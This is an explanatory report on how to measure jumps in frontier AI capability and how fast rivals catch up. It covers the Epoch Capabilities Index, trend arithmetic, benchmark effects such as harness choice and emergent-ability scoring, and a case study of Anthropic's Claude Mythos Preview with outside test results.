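# Capability jumps in frontier AI releases and how quickly rivals match them

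## What is a capability jump, and what does it mean to be months behind?

A capability jump in artificial intelligence (AI) is the release of a model that performs much better than the best model before it. A model is a program, usually one that reads and writes text, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that its developer has tuned on large amounts of data. Three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released every record-setting model from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the summer of 2026, according to figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Their followers include xAI and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. Commentators often describe the gap in time, calling a follower "six months behind". The phrase has several meanings, which can give quite different numbers for the same two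 developers.

The frontier is the highest capability any released model has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. Researchers compare models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. For example, FrontierMath tests models on very hard math problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests them on repairing real software.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, though it labels that estimate speculative. It estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth as many for Kimi K2.5, released almost six months later, yet the two models score within two points of each other on Epoch's capability index. Training compute is therefore a poor proxy for capability, at least when comparing models released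 at different times. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on how rival countries might verify a pause in AI development, uses "compute" more broadly to mean all the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer uses. The developer has to divide these resources between training, serving customers and safety research.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners, and customers use it over the internet, often through a programming interface (an API). American and Chinese companies produce both kinds. OpenAI, an American company, released the parameters of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, while Alibaba, a Chinese company, offered its Qwen3-Max only through an API. Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones therefore measure something different from estimates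 of how far China trails the United States, even if the same Chinese models often appear in both.

### One scale for many tests

A single benchmark is poorly suited to measuring jumps over several years. Early models all score near zero on a hard test and later models all score near 100% on an easy one, so the scores don't show real differences between them. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models run out of room to improve their scores. Developers also report results on different tests, so two models may have few benchmarks in common.

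The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates statistically from many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who took different exams.

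The underlying problem is that a score of 60% could come from an able model on a hard test or from a weak model on an easy one. Overlap between models and tests resolves the ambiguity. Suppose model A scores 80% on test X and 50% on test Y, which suggests that Y is harder. Model B has never taken X, but scores 70% on Y. If the two tests behave alike, B is more able than A and would probably score above 80% on X. Epoch's software makes all such comparisons at once, looking for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole body of results. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation that links them:

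expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The model's ability is its ECI, and when that equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope describes how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To raise its expected score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The same improvement in a model can therefore look large on one test and modest on another, which is a good reason to distrust claims of a jump that rest on a single benchmark.

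The equation doesn't fix the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty, for example, leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and an eight-point difference is two fifths of the gap between those two models. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is a separate measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Epoch doesn't use release dates or compute to calculate the scores, so the method doesn't assume the steady rise over time that Epoch found in the data.

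Three features of the index matter for measuring jumps.

Epoch's scores are uncertain. It publishes a 90% interval for each model, and near the frontier in 2026 that interval often spans five or six points, which is more than most new records improve on the previous best. Epoch also includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, because results near either end are poor measures of ability. A very strong model, or one that few outsiders can test, may therefore be hard to score.

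The scores also change when Epoch AI refits the index to new results. In Epoch's data for an analysis running to late May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, a model two weeks older, scored 155.9. In the data of 1 September, they scored 154.6 and 156.2, so the newer model no longer ranked above the older one.

No single number can describe everything a model does, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates the index separately for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. A model can make a large jump in one of these and a small one overall. Developers can also tune a model to do well on known benchmarks, in which case the index overstates the model's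 abilities elsewhere.

### The size of a jump

There are two ways to size a jump on such a scale. A record step is the number of points by which a new model beats the previous best model on the same measure. An advance above trend is the number of points by which it beats what the earlier trend predicted for its release date. Dividing by the slope of the trend turns those points into time:

months above trend = 12 × (score − trend score at that date) ÷ trend slope per year

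Researchers measured technological jumps in units of time before the current run of AI models. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, part of a research project on the history of technology, defined the size of a jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. If a quantity had been growing by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, the gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump was 95 years. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* used a similar measure to put a 2007 jump in computer chess at a bit over five years. Months are the natural unit for AI models now because new ones arrive every few weeks.

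GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April 2026, shows how the formula works. It scored 161.7 against the previous record of 158.6, a record step of about 3.2 points when calculated from unrounded scores. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That line rises by 14 points a year and stands at 160.1 on the release date. The advance above trend is therefore 1.6 points, or about 1.4 months of progress at that rate (12 × 1.58 ÷ 14).

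A model can set a new record without being ahead of the trend. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it beat the old record by 2.8 points with a score of 153.1, but the same trend line had already reached 154.1. The new record therefore came almost a month later than the trend predicted. Much of the gain made up for slow progress at the frontier in the preceding weeks. AI Impacts applies the same rule in its method, so a century without progress followed by a century's worth at once does not count as a discontinuity.

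How many months a model is ahead of trend depends heavily on how the trend line is drawn. Epoch fitted its line in September 2026 to all thirteen record-setting reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 Pro, which pulled the line towards its own score. A line fitted to the same scores for only the eleven earlier models reaches 159.4 on GPT-5.5 Pro's release date and rises by 13.4 points a year, which puts GPT-5.5 Pro about two months above trend. The slope matters as much. Epoch finds that the frontier of non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a four-point lead over the trend equals eight months, compared with three and a half on the steeper line for reasoning models. The score itself is also uncertain. Depending on where its true score lies within the 90% interval, GPT-5.5 Pro could be anywhere from one month below Epoch's line to four months above it.

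After a large surplus, progress may return to its old rate from a higher level, or the rate itself may change, and nobody can tell which on the day of the release. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a one-off rise and a subsequent trend two to three times as steep with the reasoning models, on three of the four measures it examined. Those three measures lean towards mathematics and programming.

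### Three measures of being behind

Matching time is the time between one developer's release of a model and a rival's release of one with equal measured capability. It is defined for a pair of models, and we can know it only after the rival has caught up.

Calendar lag on a given day is the time since the frontier model was last no better than the follower's current best model. To measure it for open-weight models, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available each day, finds the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better, and counts the days since. The definition of "significantly" has a large effect. The average lag for early 2026 is four months under Epoch's lenient test of equality and six months under a strict one.

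The capability gap is also measured on a given day, but in points, as the difference in score between the frontier and the follower's best model. Gan distinguishes the lag and this gap from catch-up time, which is how long the follower would take to overtake the leader if the leader stopped improving. Catch-up time is a prediction from a theory of how followers advance, whereas one can read the lag and the gap off a table of dated scores.

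A simplified example shows how these differ. Suppose the leader releases a model every six months, each 8 points better than the last, and the follower matches each one five months after its release. If the leader reaches 150 at month 0, 158 at month 6 and 166 at month 12, the follower reaches 150 at month 5, 158 at month 11 and 166 at month 17.

| Months | Frontier | Follower's best | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
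|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 11 | 158 | 150 | 8 points | climbs from 0 to 5 months |
| 11 to 12 | 158 | 158 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 to 17 | 166 | 158 | 8 points | climbs from 0 to 5 months |
| 17 to 18 | 166 | 166 | 0 | 0 |

The matching time is always five months. The capability gap is 8 points for the first five months of each cycle and zero for the sixth. One day after the leader's release, the follower is 8 points behind, but its calendar lag is only one day because the frontier was at the follower's level the day before. The lag then grows by a day each day until the follower catches up, when it drops to zero. It averages 2.5 months over the first five months and about 2.1 months over the whole cycle.

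Another way to measure the lag is by the age of the leader's model that the follower has matched. Just before month 11, the follower's best model is as good as one the leader released eleven months earlier. That age varies between five and eleven months and averages eight. The follower can therefore be correctly described as two, five or eight months behind, depending on the measure.

The pace of releases also affects the average lag. Suppose the leader releases the same progress in smaller pieces, 4 points every three months, and the follower still matches each piece after five months. The calendar lag now moves between two and five months and averages three and a half, although neither side has become faster or slower. The average capability gap stays at 6.7 points. Since the leader gains 16 points a year, this gap equals five months of its progress, the same as the matching time. Real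 developers are less regular, but the example suggests reading any average lag together with the average gap and the leader's rate of progress.

### Which date starts the clock

All these measures need a release date, which could be the date of any of four stages. Completion is when the developer finishes training the model. Internal use begins when the developer's staff start working with it. In a restricted release, selected customers or partners get access. In a public release, any customer can use the model, or anyone can download it. These stages can be months apart, and the choice of date matters a great deal for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026.

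OpenAI's o3 shows how much the choice of starting date can change the measured lag. Epoch AI lists its publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its results, and its release date as 16 April 2025. A rival that released an equal model in mid-June 2025 would have been two months behind counting from o3's release, but almost six counting from the announcement. Similarly, if a leader holds back a finished model for three months and the follower does not, comparing public release dates makes the follower look three months faster than it was.

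The public record is biased in the same direction. Epoch can score only models with enough published results, and it notes that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Followers have unreleased models too, so the gap between two developers' internal models could be larger or smaller than the gap between their products. Matching times from public releases describe when capabilities became available to others, but they are weaker evidence of when each developer first had them.

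### Diffusion to rivals and adoption

"Diffusion" has two senses in this debate. Diffusion to rivals is the spread of a capability from the developer that first had it to other developers. Gan models one part of this, the transfer of knowledge from the leader to the follower, separately from the progress the follower makes through its own research. The other sense is adoption, the spread of AI use through firms, governments and an economy. Either can happen without the other. A country's hospitals and banks may use a foreign model heavily while none of its developers could build one, and a developer may match the frontier in a country where few firms have any use for its model.

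Governments can intervene across borders in two main ways. Chip controls limit exports of advanced AI chips or the machines that make them, or remote access to such chips. Model controls limit foreign access to AI models.

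## How large an advance has a single release brought?

Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026, developers set 17 new records on the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026. The table lists each record holder with its record step and, in the last column, its distance in points from Epoch's trend on the release date. The trend is Epoch's line for non-reasoning models (6 points a year) for the first five models, and its line for reasoning models (14 points a year) from o1-mini onwards.

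| Release | Model | ECI | Record step | Above or below trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 126.2 | unknown | +3.2 |
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 126.5 | 0.3 | −2.7 |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 127.6 | 1.1 | −2.3 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 128.8 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 130.0 | 1.2 | −1.1 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 136.6 | 6.6 | −0.7 |
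| Dec 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | 142.7 | 6.0 | +1.6 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 144.6 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 147.1 | 2.4 | +1.4 |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro (OpenAI) | 147.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | 2.5 | −0.1 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 150.3 | 0.3 | −2.2 |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 153.1 | 2.8 | −1.0 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 155.1 | 2.0 | +0.1 |
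| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | 156.2 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 158.6 | 2.3 | +0.3 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 161.7 | 3.2 | +1.6 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 162.5 | 0.8 | +0.5 |

The median step is 2.0 points, or a little under two months of progress at the recent rate, and ten of the seventeen steps are between 1 and 3 points. The two large exceptions are o1-mini and o1, which together account for 12.7 of the 36.3 points gained over the period. They arrived within six months of the previous record.

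Many of the smaller steps are hard to tell from noise. Epoch AI counts any rise as a new record, however slight, and a later refit can cancel one. In its data running to June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro 161.3, so Fable 5 had not set a record. GPT-5.5 Pro's step was 1.6 points in Epoch's data from May and twice that by September. o1-mini and o1 are the only new record holders whose 90% intervals lie wholly above the previous record holder's score and interval.

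The table is missing two jumps that may be the largest. Epoch lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score. GPT-4's jump is also unknown, because the public index leaves out models from before 2023. The oldest scored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, from June 2023, is 13 points below GPT-4. If OpenAI's best model before GPT-4 was about as good as that version, GPT-4's jump was twice as large as any in the table.

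### The first reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch scored o1-mini slightly higher, but o1-preview, which scored 135.8, is a good worked example because it was the preview of the full o1.

o1-preview beat the previous record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0, by 5.8 points. Sonnet had come out 84 days earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced about 15 points a year after April 2024, which would have added 3.5 points in that time. The remaining 2.3 points equal a little under two months of progress at that pace (12 × 2.3 ÷ 15).

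This assumes that Sonnet itself was on trend. If it was a point below trend, o1-preview was only about one month ahead. The assumed rate of progress matters more. According to the same analysis, the frontier had been rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024. At that rate we would have expected a gain of only 1.8 points in 84 days, and o1-preview would have been six months ahead.

Which rate to use is unclear because Epoch AI's analyses put the change of pace at different dates. Epoch AI first found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October. Its later analysis instead draws separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. On the first account, o1-preview was modestly above a trend that had already steepened, while on the second, reasoning models caused the steepening.

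How large an advance the full o1 was, when it was released in December 2024, depends on which trend line it is compared with. It was 8.4 points above Epoch's line for non-reasoning models, or about sixteen months of progress at that line's slope, but only 1.6 points, or six weeks, above the line for reasoning models. Nobody could have drawn the reasoning line at the time, since nearly all the models on it came later, but with hindsight it is the better guide. If o1 had been a one-off leap, the frontier should have gone back to rising by 6 points a year from a higher level. Instead, it kept rising at the faster pace for at least another eighteen months.

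An earlier fit of the same statistical model divides the gain between the two releases differently. Ho and colleagues reported scores on another scale, which we can convert to ECI points using the two models that anchor the ECI. The converted scores put o1-mini about 8.3 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 only another 2.9 above o1-mini. The total of 11.2 is close to the 12.7 in the September 2026 data. We can be fairly confident that the frontier rose by more than 10 points in the second half of 2024, but much less confident about how much of that rise came from each release.

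Since then, no record holder has been more than 1.6 points above the trend line for reasoning models, which is well within the normal scatter. As of early September 2026, Epoch's 90% prediction band for the next record holder reaches 5.5 points above the line. A new model would have to be nearly five months ahead of trend to exceed it.

### What produces a jump

A jump can come from a new training method, a larger training run, progress that accumulated between releases, or the way people measure it. Developers rarely publish enough to separate these causes, and they often change several things at once.

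A new training method is the most likely explanation for o1's advance. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted many problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. Training then made the kinds of reasoning that reached correct answers more likely. The model could also use more computation on a hard question by thinking for longer. The training method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

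The pattern of gains fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures but found no change of pace on a fourth, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers' reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. It also warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could have missed a change of pace.

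GPT-4 is the usual example of a jump from a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, nearly seventy times the 3.1 × 10²³ used for GPT-3 in 2020. Larger runs may well have helped GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 too, but they were not enough to put either model at the frontier. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's largest model at the time but did not use o1-style reasoning. It scored 137.6, the best result for a non-reasoning model but 5 points below o1, which was released two months earlier. Epoch also estimates, speculatively, that xAI used more than seven times as much training compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out four weeks before GPT-5 and scored about 3 points lower.

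Progress can also build up between releases and arrive all at once, which is clearest when a new model is compared with the same developer's previous one. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came 166 days after the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 7.2 points more. That looks like a larger jump than o1's, but the frontier trend would have brought 6.4 points in that time. OpenAI had raised the record in the meantime, so Gemini 3 Pro beat it by only 2.8 points.

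Version numbers can hide or exaggerate an advance. Epoch AI compared the gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with those from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and found dramatic improvements both times on the benchmarks people cared about then. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-5 is 23.8 points above GPT-4 but only 2.5 above o3-pro, which held the record when GPT-5 was released. OpenAI had already delivered most of the improvement in models with other names, such as o1 and o3. If it had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the public would have seen the whole gain as one jump, even though the research might have gone no faster.

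### When the measurement makes the jump

Jumps look far larger on single benchmarks than on the ECI. This is partly because benchmark scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability grows, in the model that Ho and colleagues fitted. On ARC-AGI, where the curve's slope is 0.21, a model that gains 3 ECI points near the middle of the curve goes from about 42% to 58%. A model that starts at 2% and gains the same 3 points stays below 4%. Scores on a hard new test can therefore barely move for months and then rise suddenly, while general ability grows steadily.

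The most striking recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best frontier model around its launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more than doubled that in September, with 62.7%. On the ECI, Astra's record step was about 2 points.

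These results can be reconciled, because a small general advance can double a model's score on one test. Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 are 6.6 points apart on Epoch's index (ECI). Fitting the S-curve to their two ARC-AGI-3 scores gives a slope of about 0.67, three times as steep as for ARC-AGI. On a curve that steep, about 2 more ECI points would take a model from 30% to 63%. This is a rough calculation from two models by one developer, and Astra's lead over Opus 5 may differ from its record step, which is measured from whichever model led the index just before. The ECI could also understate an advance, because it would average away a large gain in the one skill that a benchmark tests.

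The Foundation also obtained a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day by using a different harness, the software that presents the task to the model, manages its record of earlier moves and carries out its actions. This harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. With the Foundation's standard harness, which it treats as the fair basis for comparing developers, Astra scored 62.7%. Changing the harness therefore added 37 percentage points, more than the 33 that separated Astra from Opus 5. The higher score may be a good guide to what a customer could get out of the model with suitable software, but it is a misleading measure of the jump from one model to the next unless both models had equally suitable software.

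The ECI reduces such problems but does not remove them. Ho and colleagues note that the outside results in their data generally came from tests that used different software for different models. Epoch AI accepts that developers may choose to report flattering scores, and tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory asked whether newer benchmarks demand more multi-step reasoning, and whether the change of trend would disappear after correcting for this. If they do, an index built from them would rise faster when models learned to reason, even if their other abilities were improving no faster. Gregory also thought it plausible that important work demands more reasoning as it gets harder, in which case the index would still track the abilities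 that matter.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden jumps on benchmarks before the current run of models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it can't be predicted from the smaller models' results. In one example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers, but accuracy rose sharply at that size. If such cases were common, training a somewhat larger model could produce a dangerous ability with no sign of it beforehand.

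Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had often created the jump. If an answer has ten symbols and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each symbol right 50% of the time, independently, passes 0.1% of the time. At 80% accuracy per symbol it passes 11% of the time, and at 95% it passes 60% of the time. Accuracy per symbol can therefore improve gradually while the pass rate stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, much of the abruptness disappeared. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

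Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a threshold. This pattern remained under smoother scoring, so the scoring method does not explain every threshold. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) showed that some thresholds can be predicted. They gave smaller models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the shift to estimate when it would appear without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute.

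The best way to score a jump depends on the question. Partial credit is the better measure of whether research has sped up. The pass rate may matter more to someone using the model, because a program with one serious error fails and an attack that completes nine of ten steps may achieve nothing. A model can therefore be only two months ahead of trend in general ability and still be the first able to finish a particular kind of work.

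### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same advance would have taken at the previous rate of progress. It examined nearly forty trends, from the size of ships to the temperatures at which materials become superconducting, and found ten jumps of more than a century. One was the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, which cut the time to send a short message across the ocean. The first nuclear weapons were among the largest jumps, putting explosive power per unit of weight several thousand years ahead of its trend.

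No release in Epoch's table comes close to this. Even on the older, flatter line, o1 was only sixteen months ahead, against about five years for the 2007 jump in computer chess. But counting in years makes jumps look bigger in slow-moving fields. If a quantity has barely grown for centuries, a moderate improvement equals a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. At 14 points a year, a ten-year jump on the ECI would take 140 points, almost four times the gain since GPT-4. AI models could change enormously in a single release without reaching a threshold that suits bridges or ships. AI Impacts also looked mainly at trends in which somebody suspected a jump, so we can't use its ten cases to estimate how common jumps are across all technologies.

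In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) studied one industry more systematically, using about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. Each capability was a single numerical property of a type of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year they took the value that only the best 1% of products reached, and they defined the frontier as the best such value so far. They counted a rise of at least 26% since the previous usable year as a substantial advance, and grouped advances in consecutive years into one episode.

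Across 29 hand-picked capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes (77.8%) lasted a single year. The share stayed between 72% and 83% as the threshold varied from about 12% to a doubling. In 73 three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied an average of 79.3% of the total improvement. Progress at the frontier of these components seems to come in short bursts separated by long pauses.

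The study's design produces some of this pattern. A frontier defined as the best value so far can only stay level or rise, as M'Hamdi and Jeong point out, and a gap in the data can make several years of progress look like one. The threshold also contributes. If a property improved by 20% every year except one, when it improved by 30%, only that year would count as an advance, and it would form a one-year episode in an almost steady trend. Over the three years starting with that advance, though, the first year would supply only 42% of the improvement, so the reported 79.3% suggests real concentration in at least some components. M'Hamdi and Jeong say that showing a punctuated process would require comparing the data with models of smooth progress and of rare events, which they have not done.

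They also tried to forecast the advances, using a wider set of 204 capabilities. One forecast used only the history of the frontier. The other added twenty indicators of the surrounding market, such as competition between manufacturers and the spread of products below the frontier. Adding these made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. Their data lacked prices and sales, so better indicators may exist.

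Annual data of this kind would be too coarse to show the jumps in AI. On Epoch's scores, the frontier rose by 16.5 points in 2024, the year of o1, and by 12.4 points in 2025. Two releases supplied more than three quarters of the 2024 gain, while no release in 2025 added as much as 3 points. The annual totals show only that the frontier rose somewhat faster in 2024.

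## How large was the jump of Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave only selected organisations access. Epoch AI has no overall score for it, so the main measurement of its general ability comes from Anthropic. It is still the best-documented jump so far, because Anthropic published its method, several outside groups tested the model, and later Anthropic models show whether the advance lasted.

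### Five months above Anthropic's own trend

A system card is the technical document that a developer publishes with a model. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Nine days later, in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, it put a size on the jump. It fitted a straight line to the eight models that had set Anthropic's own records up to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it:

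12 × 5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 5.1 months of progress

Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the same line, or less than a month ahead of it, which is within the line's usual error. Anthropic conceded at the time that Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

The five months are in addition to the progress expected from the trend. Mythos Preview came 61 days after Opus 4.6, and the trend line rises by about 2.3 points in that time. Mythos Preview was therefore about 8 points above the line's level in early February, which makes seven months of progress in two. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post on the jump, also gives a gain of about 8 points, based on Anthropic's graph. The title's figure of over eight months comes from multiplying the two months by 4.28, Anthropic's highest estimate of how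 much its progress had sped up.

Anthropic's estimates range from 1.86 to 4.28 because it placed the break in the trend at three different models. For each, it fitted one line before the break and another after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, according to the same post. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4.

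Most of this difference comes from the length of the later period. A jump of 5.8 points spread over the 61 days since Opus 4.6 adds about 35 points a year to the slope. Spread over the 134 days since Opus 4.5, it adds about 16. The same jump can look like a doubling or a quadrupling of the pace, and with the later break the new slope depends almost entirely on one model. The advance above trend is the better measure here because it doesn't require choosing a break.

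### Why Anthropic's scores are not Epoch's

Anthropic used Epoch's statistical method with different data. Its fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets of results is weak. Anthropic warns against comparing its scores directly with Epoch's, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both scales.

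The choice of benchmarks is also Anthropic's greatest worry about its result. It used the tests its staff already tracked, and a different reasonable selection could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. A developer may also work hardest on the skills it measures internally. Anthropic repeated the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably.

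Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score less certain. In the Claude Mythos 5 card, published in June, Anthropic gave the best version of Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the trend line is held fixed, an interval of that width means the jump could be anywhere from about three to nine months. Anthropic calculated the interval by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of its benchmarks, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the whole collection favours Anthropic's models.

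### A smaller jump for the industry

Two critics thought the jump was less impressive than Anthropic's graph suggested. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and found a smaller advance. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, argued that Mythos Preview was not far off the trend.

Naam's conversion may be flawed. He had a Claude Opus model do it, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that most of his scores matched the public ones, but his score for Claude 3 Opus did not. An error in the score of such an early model could skew the whole conversion and shift the scores at the top.

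Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, allows a separate rough check. Epoch scored it at 162.5. On Anthropic's scale, Mythos 5 is 2.4 points above the best version of Mythos Preview. If a point is worth about the same on both scales at this level, Mythos Preview would score about 160.1 on Epoch's. Epoch's industry trend line for reasoning models stood at about 159.5 on 7 April. Mythos Preview would be 0.6 points above that trend, or about two weeks ahead of it, and 1.5 points above the previous record holder, GPT-5.4 Pro.

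This estimate is uncertain because Epoch's intervals near the frontier span five or six points. The true figure could be anywhere from two months below the trend to three months above it. Fable 5's safeguards may also have lowered some of its scores. But even the top of that range is less than five months.

The two results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind. On Epoch's index, no Anthropic model held the record from September 2024, when o1-mini overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until Fable 5 in June 2026. Much of Anthropic's jump above its own trend was therefore probably catching up with OpenAI and Google. Marcus seems to be right about general ability across the industry, while Anthropic's five-month figure measures how far it moved from its own earlier trend.

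### What outside testers found

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses tasks that skilled people have also done to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR estimated this at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with a wide confidence interval for the latter. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

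That result is consistent with both a large jump and no jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that horizons have doubled every three months since 2024. Two months of progress at that rate would have raised Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 19. The same post converted Anthropic's jump into a horizon of 87 hours. Both horizons are longer than METR's tasks can reliably measure.

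The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used a test that leaves more room for scores to improve. The model gets an objective on a simulated computer network and must find and carry out a long chain of actions without help. One network requires 32 steps, of which Opus 4.6 had completed 16 on average. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development, did so in 6 of 10.

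The difference between the two checkpoints is weaker evidence than it looks. If they were equally capable, ten attempts each would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. The score also counts only attempts that finish the whole chain, so a small gain in reliability can double it. If all steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish three times in ten and at 98.4% to finish six times in ten.

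Before the release, an outside partner also gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them and Opus 4.6 two. From a simplified version of the task, the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test what Mythos Preview found. The model had limited time and might have done better with more. But the task gave quick, clear feedback, which much real research does not, and the model was overconfident and tested its ideas too little.

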